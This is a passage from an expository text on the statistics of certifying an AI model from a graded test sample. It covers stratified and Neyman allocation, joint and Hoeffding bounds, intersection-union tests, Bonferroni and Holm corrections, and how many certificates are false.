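0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.885.

With a budget of 3,000 questions, the tester still has to decide how many to draw from each pool and estimate how far below 0.885 the true average might be.

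### Three ways to draw the questions

The simplest design draws all 3,000 questions from the mixture, picking a pool at random each time. Every answer is then an independent draw from the scope, so the bounds for a single pool apply unchanged. The number of questions from each pool varies by chance. The law pool will supply about 300, and between 267 and 333 in most samples.

*Stratified sampling* removes that element of chance by drawing a fixed number of questions from each pool. In the proportional version, these numbers are proportional to the weights, so arithmetic gets 1,800 questions, chemistry 900 and law 300. The plain average of all 3,000 scores then equals the weighted average.

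Proportional sampling is never less precise than drawing from the mixture. Write σ_k² for the variance of the scores within pool k. The variance of a score drawn from the mixture has two parts:

σ² = Σ w_kσ_k² + Σ w_k(μ_k − μ)².

The second part comes from differences between the pools, and fixing the number of questions per pool eliminates it. An earlier version of the paper by Spertus and colleagues traces this result, for yes-or-no outcomes, to Cournot in 1843. In the example, if each pool's scores vary as much as its average allows, the first part is 0.0908 and the second is 0.0110. A tester drawing from the mixture would need about 3,360 questions to match the precision of 3,000 questions allocated proportionally. The reduction is modest because law, the pool that differs most, has only a tenth of the weight.

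The third design samples the pools in other proportions and corrects for this afterwards. With 1,000 questions per pool, the plain average of the 3,000 scores is 0.80, which describes a scope where the three subjects count equally. To recover 0.885, the tester has to weight the pool averages, which amounts to counting each arithmetic answer 1.8 times, each chemistry answer 0.9 times and each law answer 0.3 times. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, warns against confusing the weights that define the target with the shares that decide where to collect data. The two may differ, provided the calculation uses both. A tester might choose equal numbers to learn more about law, or might already have 1,000 graded answers per subject.

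All three designs need random draws with known probabilities within each pool, because correct pool weights cannot fix biased selection inside a pool. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows the effect of biased selection, using a dataset of conversations that the users themselves had graded. The error persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

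### Dividing the questions among the pools

If the aim is a precise estimate of the average, there is a best way to divide the questions. The variance of the weighted average is

V = Σ w_k²σ_k² / n_k,

where n_k is the number of questions from pool k. One more question in pool k lowers V by about w_k²σ_k²/n_k². If this gain were larger in one pool than in another, moving a question to the first pool would help, so at the best division the gains are equal. That means w_kσ_k/n_k is the same for every pool, and therefore

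n_k = n × w_kσ_k / Σ w_jσ_j.

This is *Neyman allocation*, named after Jerzy Neyman for his 1934 paper, although Tchouproff had derived it in 1923. It assigns more questions to pools with larger weights and to pools whose scores vary more. The smallest possible variance is (Σ w_kσ_k)²/n.

The table applies the rule to the school's pools, using the largest standard deviation possible for each average. For scores between 0 and 1 with an average of x, this is √(x(1 − x)).

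| Design | Arithmetic | Chemistry | Law | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | about 1,800 | about 900 | about 300 | 0.0058 |
| Proportional | 1,800 | 900 | 300 | 0.0055 |
| Neyman | 1,368 | 1,120 | 512 | 0.0052 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0056 |

The differences are tiny. Neyman allocation would matter more if answers were nearly uniform in one pool and erratic in another, or if grading costs differed. When an answer in pool k costs c_k to grade, Hait gives the classical rule as n_k proportional to w_kσ_k/√c_k. If arithmetic answers cost $5 each, chemistry answers $20 and law answers $50, the shares become 65%, 27% and 8%. Law's share falls slightly below its weight because lawyers are expensive.

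The rule also requires standard deviations, which are unknown before the test. A tester can estimate them from a pilot sample, but only roughly if the pilot is small. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested whether such refinements help. They replayed the grading of 19 question-answering systems, revealing human grades only for the answers each procedure selected. They pooled answers by automatic score rather than by topic. An adaptive method for choosing which answers people should grade beat its own uniform control for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat plain proportional sampling for only four. When they used the pilot grades both to set the allocation and to compute the final estimate, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Unequal allocation could increase the error when confident automatic scores led the procedure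 to collect too few grades where human judgments varied widely.

*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) is more favourable to unequal allocation. It studies estimates in which a machine grades everything and people grade a sample to correct it, and derives a Neyman-type rule that assigns more human grading to groups where the machine's errors vary most. Stratifying helps in that setting if the machine's grades are too high in some groups and too low in others. The school has no machine grader to correct, so proportional sampling is the sensible default. The rate of ridiculous answers is a stronger reason to use it.

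### Adding up the bounds of the pools

An obvious way to bound the scope's average from below is to compute a lower bound for each pool and take their weighted sum. This sum can be wrong only if at least one pool's bound is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the pools' separate failure probabilities. Giving each of K pools a failure probability of δ/K therefore keeps the total within δ. For three pools and δ = 0.05, each bound may be wrong in at most 1.67% of samples. If the pools' samples are independent, each bound can have a slightly higher failure rate, 1 − 0.95^(1/3) = 1.70%. Spertus and colleagues use this version, known as Šidák's correction.

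If each pool's bound is computed at the full 5% instead of a divided share, the combined bound is not guaranteed in general to fail at most 5% of the time. Suppose a contrived method gives a lower bound that equals the true score in 95% of samples and equals 1 in the rest. This is a valid 95% bound for each pool, but the weighted sum is too high whenever any pool's bound is too high. With three independent pools, that happens in 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of tests. Limiting each bound's failure rate to 5% doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit how far a bound is above the true score when it fails or determine how far below it is when it holds.

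Using the full δ for each pool can be safe for particular methods. For example, adding three Hoeffding bounds at 5% each always gives a wider margin than the weighted Hoeffding bound below, which is proved separately. In large samples with roughly bell-shaped errors, even 5% per pool is too cautious, because the pools seldom all err that much in the same direction. In *MOVER confidence intervals for a difference or ratio effect parameter*, Tang (2021) calculates the level at which added intervals match an ordinary interval for the whole. Under proportional sampling in the example, this approximation allows each pool's bound to be wrong 17% of the time, ten times the 1.67% that works for every method and every population. Spertus and colleagues simulated unadjusted pool bounds only to see how well any method that adds bounds could do, and they note that leaving out the adjustment does not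 guarantee validity.

The price of the safe division is a very loose bound. Imagine 1,000 questions per pool and not one ridiculous answer. At δ/3 each pool's upper bound is

1 − (0.05/3)^(1/1,000) = 0.0041,

and since the weights sum to 1, so is the bound for the scope. For the true rate to be that high, all three pools would have to be at their limits together. An assistant with a rate of 0.0041 in every pool would get through all 3,000 questions cleanly about five times in a million. The tester asked for protection against a one-in-twenty event and has paid for much more.

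Hait shows that for J equally weighted pools, adding the separate bounds gives a combined bound at least √J times as wide as a single pooled bound. For a fixed gap between the estimate and the threshold, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to J or faster. But the separate bounds are valid for all pools at once, and the tester can recombine them later with different weights.

### Weighted Hoeffding and variance-based bounds

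Hoeffding's inequality handles the weighted sum directly. Each answer from pool k contributes its score times w_k/n_k, so it can move the total by at most w_k/n_k. The margin depends on the sum of the squares of these amounts. Pool k has n_k answers, which together contribute n_k × (w_k/n_k)² = w_k²/n_k, and the bound is

lower bound = weighted average − √( (ln(1/δ)/2) × Σ w_k²/n_k ).

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses this bound to audit whether models benefit from having seen a benchmark's exact wording. Its margin, √(2 ln(2/α) Σ W²/n), looks different because its outcomes run from −1 to 1 and its interval is two-sided.

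Under proportional sampling, Σ w_k²/n_k is 1/n, so the margin is 0.022, the same as for one sample of 3,000 questions. With 1,000 questions per pool, the sum is 0.46/1,000 and the margin is 0.026. Because δ is not divided among the pools, the margin is smaller than the one from adding pool bounds when the averages are moderate. For rare ridiculous answers, Hoeffding's inequality is as useless here as it was for a single pool.

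The normal approximation extends to several pools as a *variance-based interval*, which uses each pool's sample variance s_k²:

lower bound = weighted average − 1.645 × √(Σ w_k²s_k²/n_k).

This gives 0.876 in the example, closer to the estimate than any guaranteed bound. The risk is that the sample misses rare low scores. Spertus and colleagues illustrate this with two pools of equal weight. In each, 99% of the values are about 0.505 and 1% are zero, so the true average is 0.5. A tester draws 50 values from each pool and uses a standard test, with a nominal error rate of 5%, to decide whether the average exceeds 0.5. In 37% of samples, none of the 100 values is zero. The sample variance is then zero, and the tester wrongly concludes that the average is above 0.5. The simulated error rate was about 35%, seven times the nominal rate.

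A system that usually answers well but occasionally gives an absurd answer produces scores of this shape. Opoku and Banahene always report both kinds of interval, but a certificate needs the guaranteed interval.

### Searching over every combination of pool scores

A better method considers all the pools together and asks which combinations of true rates could plausibly have produced the sample. Take a clean run again. If the pools have rates r₁, r₂ and r₃, the chance of no ridiculous answer is

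(1 − r₁)^n₁ × (1 − r₂)^n₂ × (1 − r₃)^n₃.

The tester keeps every combination for which this chance is at least δ and reports the largest weighted sum among them.

Under proportional sampling, the product for a given overall rate r is largest when all the pools have the same rate, by the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. The product is then (1 − r)^3,000, the same as if the questions had come from the mixture, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) = 0.000998. The distribution of absurd answers across the pools makes very little difference. An assistant with an overall rate of 0.001 has a 4.97% chance of a clean run if the rate is the same in every pool, and a 4.90% chance if every absurd answer is in law.

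*Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) relies on a similar result for elections. If an auditor samples precincts county by county but analyzes them as one random sample drawn with replacement, the resulting test is conservative.

If each pool instead has 1,000 clean answers, the worst case is that all the absurd answers are in arithmetic, which has the most weight per question. The rate of absurd answers there could be as high as 0.0030, and because arithmetic has a weight of 0.6, the bound for the scope is 0.0018.

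In general, when the system answers every sampled question correctly, the bound is close to ln(1/δ) times the largest w_k/n_k, where w_k is the weight of pool k and n_k is the number of questions sampled from it. The tester minimizes this largest ratio by sampling from each pool in proportion to its weight. Neyman allocation, which minimizes the standard error of the average, would reduce that standard error by 0.0003. But it would also take questions away from arithmetic and raise the bound to 0.0013, which is too high to certify the system.

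The same search works for average scores. For each combination of true pool averages, the Chernoff argument limits the chance that the weighted sample average reaches 0.885. Under proportional sampling, the worst case is again when all pools have the same true average, and the lower bound is L(0.885, 3,000, 0.05) = 0.870. With 1,000 questions per pool, the lower bound is 0.866. This second bound comes from a true average of 0.777 in arithmetic and perfect scores in chemistry and law, which is implausible given sample averages of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60. This version of the search doesn't rule that combination out because it uses only the weighted total.

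Spertus and colleagues use each pool's own record. To show that the scope's average is above 0.8, they consider every combination of pool averages whose weighted sum is 0.8, such as 0.90, 0.80 and 0.20, or 0.70, 0.95 and 0.95. For each combination, the tester starts with a stake of 1 in every pool and bets that the scores will be higher than the combination allows, multiplying the stake by 1 + λ(s − η) after each score s. Here η is the pool's supposed average and λ is the size of the bet, which the tester must choose before seeing the score. If the combination is true, the stake does not grow on average. The tester multiplies the final stakes of the three pools and rejects the combination if the product reaches 1/δ = 20, which happens at most 5% of the time when the combination is true. The assistant passes once the tester has rejected every combination.

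Multiplying the pools' factors requires far less evidence from each pool than adding corrected bounds. Three pools can reach a product of 20 with a factor of 2.7 each, whereas adding bounds with Šidák's correction requires a factor of 59 in each pool. But a combination that fits one pool well can shrink that pool's stake, so a careless betting rule can leave the test unable to certify a good system, however many questions the system answers.

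The method comes from work on election audits, where the same problem arises. California requires its counties to audit independently, but the auditor needs one conclusion about the contest. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) had already proposed the search over combinations for these audits. In the simulated audits of Spertus and colleagues, the method required substantially fewer ballots on average than earlier methods. Its main limit is computing time. A computer can search thoroughly with two or three pools, but with more pools only some betting rules are practical. One family of rules works for up to about 16 pools, and a particular rule in which the bet shrinks as η grows works for any number.

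### The verdict on 3,000 questions

The table applies the methods to the school's test, assuming the same pool averages and a clean run under both designs.

| Method | Average, proportional: lower bound | Average, 1,000 per pool: lower bound | Ridiculous answers, proportional: upper bound | Ridiculous answers, 1,000 per pool: upper bound | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bound (search) | 0.870 | 0.866 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | Yes |
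| Weighted Hoeffding | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.0223 | 0.0262 | Yes |
| Pool bounds added at δ/3 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 | Yes |
| Variance-based | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0 | 0 | No |

The choice of method hardly matters for the average score, because every lower bound is well above 0.8. But only one of the guaranteed methods, the joint bound under proportional sampling, meets the ridiculousness limit of 0.001, with an upper bound of 0.000998. The variance-based interval also meets the limit, but its upper bound of zero carries no guarantee.

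Changing the number of questions per pool lowers the sum of the pools' bounds only slightly. Hait derives the best division of questions when the bounds will be added. For bounds that shrink like 1/n, this division makes n_k proportional to the square root of the pool's weight. Arithmetic would get 1,418 questions, chemistry 1,003 and law 579, and the summed bound would fall only to 0.0037.

A tester who insists on equal numbers from each pool needs a larger budget. With the joint bound, 1,796 clean answers per pool are enough, or 5,388 in all, and grading them at $10 each costs about $54,000. With added bounds, the tester needs 4,093 per pool, or 12,279 in all, and grading costs about $123,000. Grading for the proportional design costs $30,000.

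### Choosing the weights

All these bounds assume that the weights are correct. If the assistant's users ask more law questions than the school expected, the average changes by the weight that moves times the difference in scores. Shifting 0.1 from arithmetic to law lowers the estimate by 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.035, while the sampling margin, from 0.885 down to 0.870, is 0.015. Sampling more questions would narrow that margin but would not correct the weights. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves a similar general result for question difficulty. The further a benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions is from the mix that matters, the more it can distort the difference between two models, possibly enough to reverse their order.

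*Usage* is the most natural source of weights for a school, which can count the questions its pupils ask. The count is a sample, so the weights are uncertain. If one question in ten is about law, a log of 100 questions gives that share to within about six percentage points, and a log of 1,000 to within about two. Drawing the test questions at random from the log is better, because no separate weights are then needed. Even a perfect log contains only past questions, and pupils may ask the new assistant different ones from those they asked the old one.

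*Importance* is the usual reason to weight pools by something other than usage. A wrong answer about a tenancy contract may do more harm than a wrong sum. Someone has to judge importance, but recomputing the scores with different weights shows how much the results depend on that judgment. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work, weights its grading criteria on a scale of 1, 3, 5 and 10 based on professionals' judgments. Flatter and steeper scales left the ranking of models fairly stable. One choice mattered far more in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which ties benchmark weights to work activities. Under its weights for automation, counting the leading activities equally instead of by rank produced an order that correlated only 0.33 with the original.

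Importance weights also change what the certificate means. If law makes up 10% of the questions but counts for 30% of the scope because mistakes there are serious, the certified average is no longer the average that users will experience, and a ridiculousness limit of 0.001 doesn't mean at most one absurd answer per thousand questions asked.

*Equal weights* make the overall score depend on how someone divided the subject. With three equally weighted pools, the assistant's estimated average is exactly 0.80, and the lower bound from 3,000 questions is 0.782, so the tester could not certify the assistant. If the tester splits arithmetic into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division and weights the six pools equally, the same performance gives an average of 0.875.

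Published benchmarks show similar effects:

- *NFTBench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks involving NFTs, unique digital tokens recorded on a blockchain. Among its 15 models, Haiku 5.5 falls from fourth place to sixth under an alternative weighting of the same results, while the top three stay where they are.
- *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 workplace tasks in three layers, keeps the same leader under every weighting it tries, but the middle ranks and the boundary of the top ten change.
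- *DashArena* (2026), which compares models at building data dashboards, finds that equal topic weights swap only two models whose scores already overlapped.

In these three cases the weights reordered models that were already close and did not change the leaders. A more specialized use can overturn the order. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), which argues for leaderboards that users can weight themselves, analyses a dataset that includes eight Claude models. None is in the overall top 20, but three are in the top five in the category of prompts that require precise handling of structured data. Such prompts are rare in the dataset, so this strength barely affects the overall ranking, and someone whose work consists of them would pick the wrong model from the main leaderboard.

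A certificate depends on a threshold rather than a ranking, so the school needs to know how far a score can move. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured this by assembling benchmarks with different mixtures of subjects. A model's accuracy varied across the mixtures by an average of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and by up to 7.3 points. A system within a few points of the passing grade could therefore pass or fail depending on the mixture. The school's assistant has a wider margin, with a score of 0.885 against a passing grade of 0.8, but equal weights would still eliminate it.

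Whoever will rely on the certificate should choose the weights before anyone sees the scores. A vendor who may choose them afterwards can give the most weight to the pools where the system did well. If the school cannot settle on one set of weights, it can name several plausible sets in advance and require the assistant to pass under all of them. Hait shows that this does not require dividing δ among the sets, and that the certificate then also holds for every weighted average of those sets.

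A school that may want to change the weights later needs lower bounds that hold for all K pools at once, each computed with error probability δ/K. With 1,000 questions per pool, the lower bounds are 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.816 for chemistry and 0.555 for law. If usage turns out to be 40%, 30% and 30%, the school can combine them into a lower bound of 0.782. It could then no longer certify an average of 0.8 for its pupils, although the sample average under the new weights is still 0.815.

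Under the original weights, the assistant passes despite averaging 0.60 in law. With 300 law questions sampled, the upper bound on its true law average is 0.668, so the low score is not just bad luck. The other two pools contribute 0.57 + 0.255 = 0.825 to the scope's average, which is above the passing grade. If every law answer had been bad but not ridiculous, scoring 0.01, the scope's average would have been 0.826 and its lower bound about 0.81, and the assistant would still have passed. A separate minimum score for law would have prevented the assistant from passing.

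## Dividing the failure probability among conditions

A minimum score for law would give the school's certificate a third condition, in addition to the passing grade and the ridiculousness limit. Each condition has its own test, which can give a wrong result, and the school will accept a wrong verdict at most 5% of the time. The tester has to know whether the tests must share that 5% or can each be wrong up to 5% of the time.

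Leyton-Brown and Shoham allocate δ differently for the two verdicts. Under Procedure 4.1, the pass-and-fail rule described earlier, a system passes only if both tests for passing succeed, where each test uses the full δ. It fails if either test for failing succeeds, where each test uses δ/2. Their Theorem 1 states that a verdict reached this way is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. These levels are right, but the published proof for the passing verdict has a gap.

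### Why only the failing verdict needs a correction

A system that should not pass violates at least one condition. If it violates the ridiculousness limit, its true rate is above the limit. It can pass only if its upper bound is at or below the limit, and therefore below the true rate, which happens in at most δ of all samples. Requiring the system to pass the test of its average as well cannot increase its chance of certification. The same reasoning applies if the average is the condition it violates. The probability of false certification is therefore at most δ, however many conditions there are, and even if all the tests use the same answers.

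Statisticians call this an *intersection–union test*. Berger worked it out for buyers of manufactured goods in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980; journal version 1982). His example is upholstery fabric, for which an American standard listed nine requirements, including breaking strength, resistance to abrasion and colourfastness. A realistic joint model of the nine measurements would be very hard to write down, but the buyer doesn't need one, because it is enough to test each requirement separately at the full level and accept the fabric only if it passes every test.

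Berger also showed that each test can use at most the full level δ. Under mild conditions, the chance of a wrong acceptance comes arbitrarily close to δ, and the worst case is a product that barely misses one standard and is excellent on all the others. In the school's case, this is an assistant with near-perfect scores that gives ridiculous answers at a rate just above 0.001. It answers 3,000 questions without a ridiculous answer, and so passes, 4.97% of the time.

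This is why a certificate can't relax its tests, even though requiring every test to succeed makes it hard for good systems to pass. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) attributes the lack of a correction to the researcher having only a single opportunity to make the error, and then mentions raising the level of each test to make up for low power. At 10% per test, however, the near-perfect assistant with slightly too many absurd answers could pass almost 10% of the time.

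A qualified system meets both conditions, but it is wrongly failed if it fails either test. An unluckily low average and an unluckily high count of ridiculous answers can each cause this with probability at most δ/2, so the total chance of a wrong failing verdict is at most δ, as with separate pool bounds. Dividing the permitted error this way is called the *Bonferroni correction*. Without it, the chance of failing a qualified system could approach 10%.

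The failure probabilities of the two guarantees do not need to be added. A given system is either qualified or unqualified, so only one kind of wrong verdict is possible for it.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham note that splitting δ in half is only a convenience, and any two positive shares that sum to δ will work. With 3,000 questions and equal shares, the exact binomial bound justifies failing a system after eight ridiculous answers. If the tester gives 0.04 to ridiculous answers and 0.01 to the average, seven are enough. In exchange, the highest average at which the system fails drops slightly, from 0.780 to 0.778. The tester must fix the shares before seeing any answers, since otherwise the larger share would always go to whichever condition looked worse.

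### The gap in the published proof

For the passing verdict, Leyton-Brown and Shoham define a failure as a test that succeeds although the condition it checks is false. They then bound the probability that both failures occur by δ, since it cannot exceed the probability of either one. The bound is correct, but for most systems this is the wrong event to bound.

Suppose a system has a true average of 0.9 and gives ridiculous answers at a rate of 0.0011. It should not pass, because that rate is over the limit. Yet about 3.7% of the time, it answers 3,000 questions without a ridiculous answer. Its average on those questions will almost certainly be good enough, so it receives a false certificate about as often. The proof bounds the probability that both failures occur together, which is zero for this system because its true average is above the passing grade.

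The published argument covers only a system that violates both conditions, which does need two failures to pass. An intersection–union argument repairs the proof without changing the procedure. In it, one fixes the system first, then considers a single condition which that system violates. Bounding the chance of at least one failure by adding the two probabilities is not enough, because it gives 2δ, twice the bound stated in the theorem.

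### A verdict and a pair of bounds

In the school's test, the lower bound on the average was 0.870 and the upper bound on the ridiculous rate was 0.000998. Each bound is wrong in at most 5% of samples, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. The tester may state with 95% confidence that the assistant meets the school's two thresholds, but with only 90% confidence that both bounds are correct.

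The difference arises because the thresholds are fixed. If an assistant's true average is 0.86, a lower bound of 0.870 is wrong, but the verdict that it averages at least 0.8 is still right.

A tester who wants both bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence has to divide δ between them. With equal shares, the lower bound on the average falls only from 0.870 to 0.869, but the upper bound on the ridiculous rate rises to 0.00123, so the assistant no longer meets the limit of 0.001. Meeting it would take 3,688 clean answers instead of 2,995, which adds about $7,000 in grading at $10 per answer.

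Dividing the failure probability unequally avoids nearly all of these extra questions. The average is well above the passing grade, so its condition needs only 0.001 of the 0.05, which leaves 0.049 for the condition on ridiculous answers. Then 3,015 answers are enough if none are ridiculous, and the lower bound on the average is still 0.862 if the sample average stays at 0.885.

Two papers from 2026 certify a pair of risks by allotting δ/2 to each. *SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studies factory inspection, where software may restore a blurred image before a detector looks for defects. Restoration can hide a defect from the detector or cause a false alarm. A restoration policy passes only if the upper bounds on both rates are at most 0.15. With δ = 0.10, each bound is allowed a failure probability of 0.05. In one training run, 14 hidden defects among 158 images gave a bound of 0.135,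 and 12 false alarms among 169 images gave 0.113, so the policy passed. The policy from another run had a bound of 0.038 for hidden defects but failed because its bound for false alarms was 0.168.

Yang and Wang prove a guarantee only against false certification, so each bound could have used the full 0.10. They recomputed the bounds without the division to check its effect. The bounds fell by about one percentage point, and no verdict changed.

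Dividing δ probably did change a verdict in the other paper, Wagner's (2026) *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, which certifies rules for when a language model should decline to answer. A rule may let through answers to at most 15% of the questions that have no answer, and at most 50% of the model's wrong answers to questions that do, again with δ = 0.10. For one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a single answer among 28 unanswerable questions gave a bound of 0.16 with δ split equally between the two conditions, and none of the four rules received a certificate. At the full δ the bound would have been 0.13, which is within the limit. Two of the rules would have failed on wrong answers anyway, but the split seems to have decided the result for the other two. Wagner divides δ to report the two rates separately with both bounds holding at once, but for a plain pass or fail, the division made the test stricter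 than the stated δ required.

Medical researchers have long worked with joint requirements. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document from the FDA, the US drug regulator, uses the term *co-primary endpoints* for outcomes when a treatment must show an effect on all of them. For a diagnostic system, the natural pair is sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Either is easy to achieve alone. For example, a system that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity.

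The 2018 pivotal trial of IDx-DR, an autonomous system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, enrolled 900 people and set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The 95% interval for specificity started at 88.3%, above the target, but the interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. Under the rule used for the school's certificate, which requires the confidence bound to reach the threshold, the result for sensitivity would have been inconclusive.

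### A minimum score for every pool

A system must meet every condition to pass, and a minimum for each pool adds to those conditions. With three pools there are five conditions: the passing grade, the ridiculousness limit and three minimums. The tester checks each of the five at the full δ of 0.05, and the chance of false certification remains at most 5%.

In the proportional sample of 3,000 questions, the lower bounds at the full δ are 0.936 for arithmetic, 0.819 for chemistry and 0.530 for law. If the school sets a minimum of 0.5 for every pool, the assistant passes.

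With a minimum of 0.7, arithmetic and chemistry still pass easily, but law does not pass. Deciding whether the assistant fails outright takes a separate calculation, because there are now five grounds for failing and each gets a fifth of δ, or 0.01. At that level, the upper bound on the law average is 0.683, which is below 0.7, so the assistant fails. For any minimum between 0.530 and 0.683, the verdict would be inconclusive and the school would need more law questions.

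The tester can also bound the weakest pool's average without dividing δ. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), which validates AI analysts in a set of simulated scenarios, proves that the largest of the scenarios' error bounds is a valid bound on the error in the worst scenario. By the same argument, the smallest of the pools' lower bounds is a valid lower bound for the weakest pool. The weakest pool's own bound is too high at most 5% of the time, and the smallest bound is no higher than that one. So the school may announce with 95% confidence that the assistant averages at least 0.530 in every pool. If the tester wants a separate bound for each of the three pools, and wants all three to hold together, each still needs δ/3, which lowers the bound for law to 0.518.

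Setting more minimums makes good systems more likely to fail. Suppose an assistant truly exceeds all its minimums and has a 90% chance of passing each pool's test. With ten pools and separate samples, it has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of passing them all. To pass all ten 90% of the time, it would need a 99% chance of passing each one.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give a sample size that is sufficient for this. They study whether a company can safely replace a model with a newer version that must not get noticeably worse on any group of inputs. Adapted to scores from 0 to 1, their formula for the number of questions per pool is

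n ≥ (√ln(1/δ) + √ln(K/β))² / (2γ²),

where K is the number of pools, γ is the true margin above each minimum and β is the tolerated chance that a good system fails to pass. The number of pools appears only next to β. It has no effect on the protection against false certification, but it does raise the price of a reliable pass. With a margin of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, one pool needs 528 questions, while each of ten pools needs 752, or 7,520 in all. The formula rests on Hoeffding's inequality, so a sharper bound would need fewer.

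In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, none of the proposed updates passed because the samples were too small. The new model's accuracy had to stay within 0.03 of the old one's on each of the ten digits, and there were only 35 to 37 test images per digit. With 36 images, the Hoeffding margin is about 0.41, so an update could pass only by improving on the old model by roughly 0.38 on every digit. That was impossible because the old model was already right about 95% of the time.

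When many tests are inconclusive, accepting every system that has not been shown to be bad can let harmful ones through. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an update that was slightly too harmful on one group of inputs (a loss of 0.022 against a tolerance of 0.02) and better on the other 31, with 512 examples per group. A rule that blocked the update only if it detected harm let the update through in 99.7% of 20,000 trials, while the intersection–union test let it through in 2.6%. Dividing δ among the groups makes harm harder to detect, so the first rule releases harmful updates more often. With a single group, that rule had released the harmful update 92.7% of the time.

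Dividing the failure probability δ among the groups in the intersection–union test lowered the rate of harmful releases from 2.6% to 0.05%. The undivided test already met the 5% target, and the stricter test would turn away more good updates.

### Bonferroni, Holm and separate claims

A tester needs to divide the failure probability when making several claims and wanting none of them to be false, or when any one of several results would be enough to act on. The certificate in *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on language models as graders, is an example of the first case. It gives one bound on how much a change to the grading instructions corrects and others on how much the change harms, and the failure probabilities allowed for all the bounds sum to at most δ.

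Buying a system is often a case of the second kind. If the school tests 20 assistants and will buy any that passes, each one is another chance to buy an unqualified assistant. If all 20 fall just short of qualifying, the chance that at least one passes is up to 64%. Testing each at δ/20 brings that chance back to 5%, but each assistant then needs 5,989 clean answers instead of 2,995. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, divide δ this way to choose among candidate instructions for a model that screens out attacks. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with 100 candidates, all slightly too harmful, testing each at 5% released one of them 97.5% of the time, while dividing the 5% among them reduced this to 3.0%.

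Both rules can appear in the same certificate. *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) makes three assertions, so it gives each a third of the 0.05 failure probability. One assertion is that the model's answers are preserved in every family of questions. Each family's test uses the full third, because the assertion requires all the families to pass.

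*Holm's method*, from 1979, improves on Bonferroni when there are several claims. The tester computes a *p-value* for each claim, which is the smallest level at which the test would support it. The smallest p-value has to be at most δ/K, the next at most δ/(K − 1), and so on up to δ for the last. The tester stops at the first p-value that is too large and makes only the claims before it. Suppose m of the K claims are false. When the tester reaches the first false claim, at least m claims remain, including that one, so the threshold is at most δ/m. The tester can therefore make a false claim only if at least one of the m false claims has a p-value of at most δ/m, and the chance of that is at most m × δ/m = δ.

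Suppose the school wants to list the pools in which the assistant averages at least 0.52. The p-values for arithmetic and chemistry are practically zero, and the one for law is 0.021. The Bonferroni method compares each p-value with 0.0167, so the school can't list law. Holm's method tests law's p-value last and compares it with 0.05, so the school can list all three pools.

Holm's method has no advantage over Bonferroni's for the overall failing verdict, because one violated condition is enough to fail a system and the first step of both methods uses δ/K. Holm's method helps if the tester also wants to tell the vendor which other conditions the system violates. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before use, applies Holm's method to eight criteria to limit false verdicts of failure. Without this correction, a system exactly at every limit would fail at least one of the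 eight tests 34% of the time, if the tests were independent and each had a 5% error rate.

### How many certificates are false

A failure probability of 5% limits the share of unqualified systems that pass to 5%. The share of certificates that are false can differ from 5%, because it also depends on how many unqualified systems take the test.

If 100 of 10,000 candidates are qualified and qualified systems pass 80% of the time, 80 of them receive certificates. If the other 9,900 pass 5% of the time, the most the guarantee allows, 495 of them also receive certificates. Then 495 of the 575 certificates, or 86%, are false.

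This is the worst case, since only systems right at the border pass 5% of the time. A system whose rate of ridiculous answers is 0.002, twice the limit, gets through 3,000 questions without giving one in 0.25% of attempts. If all the unqualified candidates had that rate, about 24 would pass and 23% of certificates would be false, which is much better than the worst case but still far above 5%. A buyer also rarely knows how close to the border the unqualified candidates are.

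The proof of Theorem 1 shows that, for any given system, the procedure returns a wrong verdict with probability at most δ. The theorem is worded differently: *if* the procedure reaches a verdict, the verdict is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. This is easy to misread as a claim about systems that have passed, which would be false because only 14% of passing verdicts in the first example are correct. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction about their own guarantee, which they describe as neither a probability for the observed model nor a bound conditional on release.

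Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, gives a formula for the share of passing systems that are good:

share = 1 / (1 + Ω × q/σ),

where Ω is the number of bad candidates for each good one, q is the chance that a bad one passes and σ is the chance that a good one passes. With Ω = 99, q = 0.05 and σ = 0.8, this gives the 14%. A school that wanted at most 5% of certificates to be false would need q to be about 0.0004, if good systems still passed 80% of the time. That takes about 7,760 clean answers.

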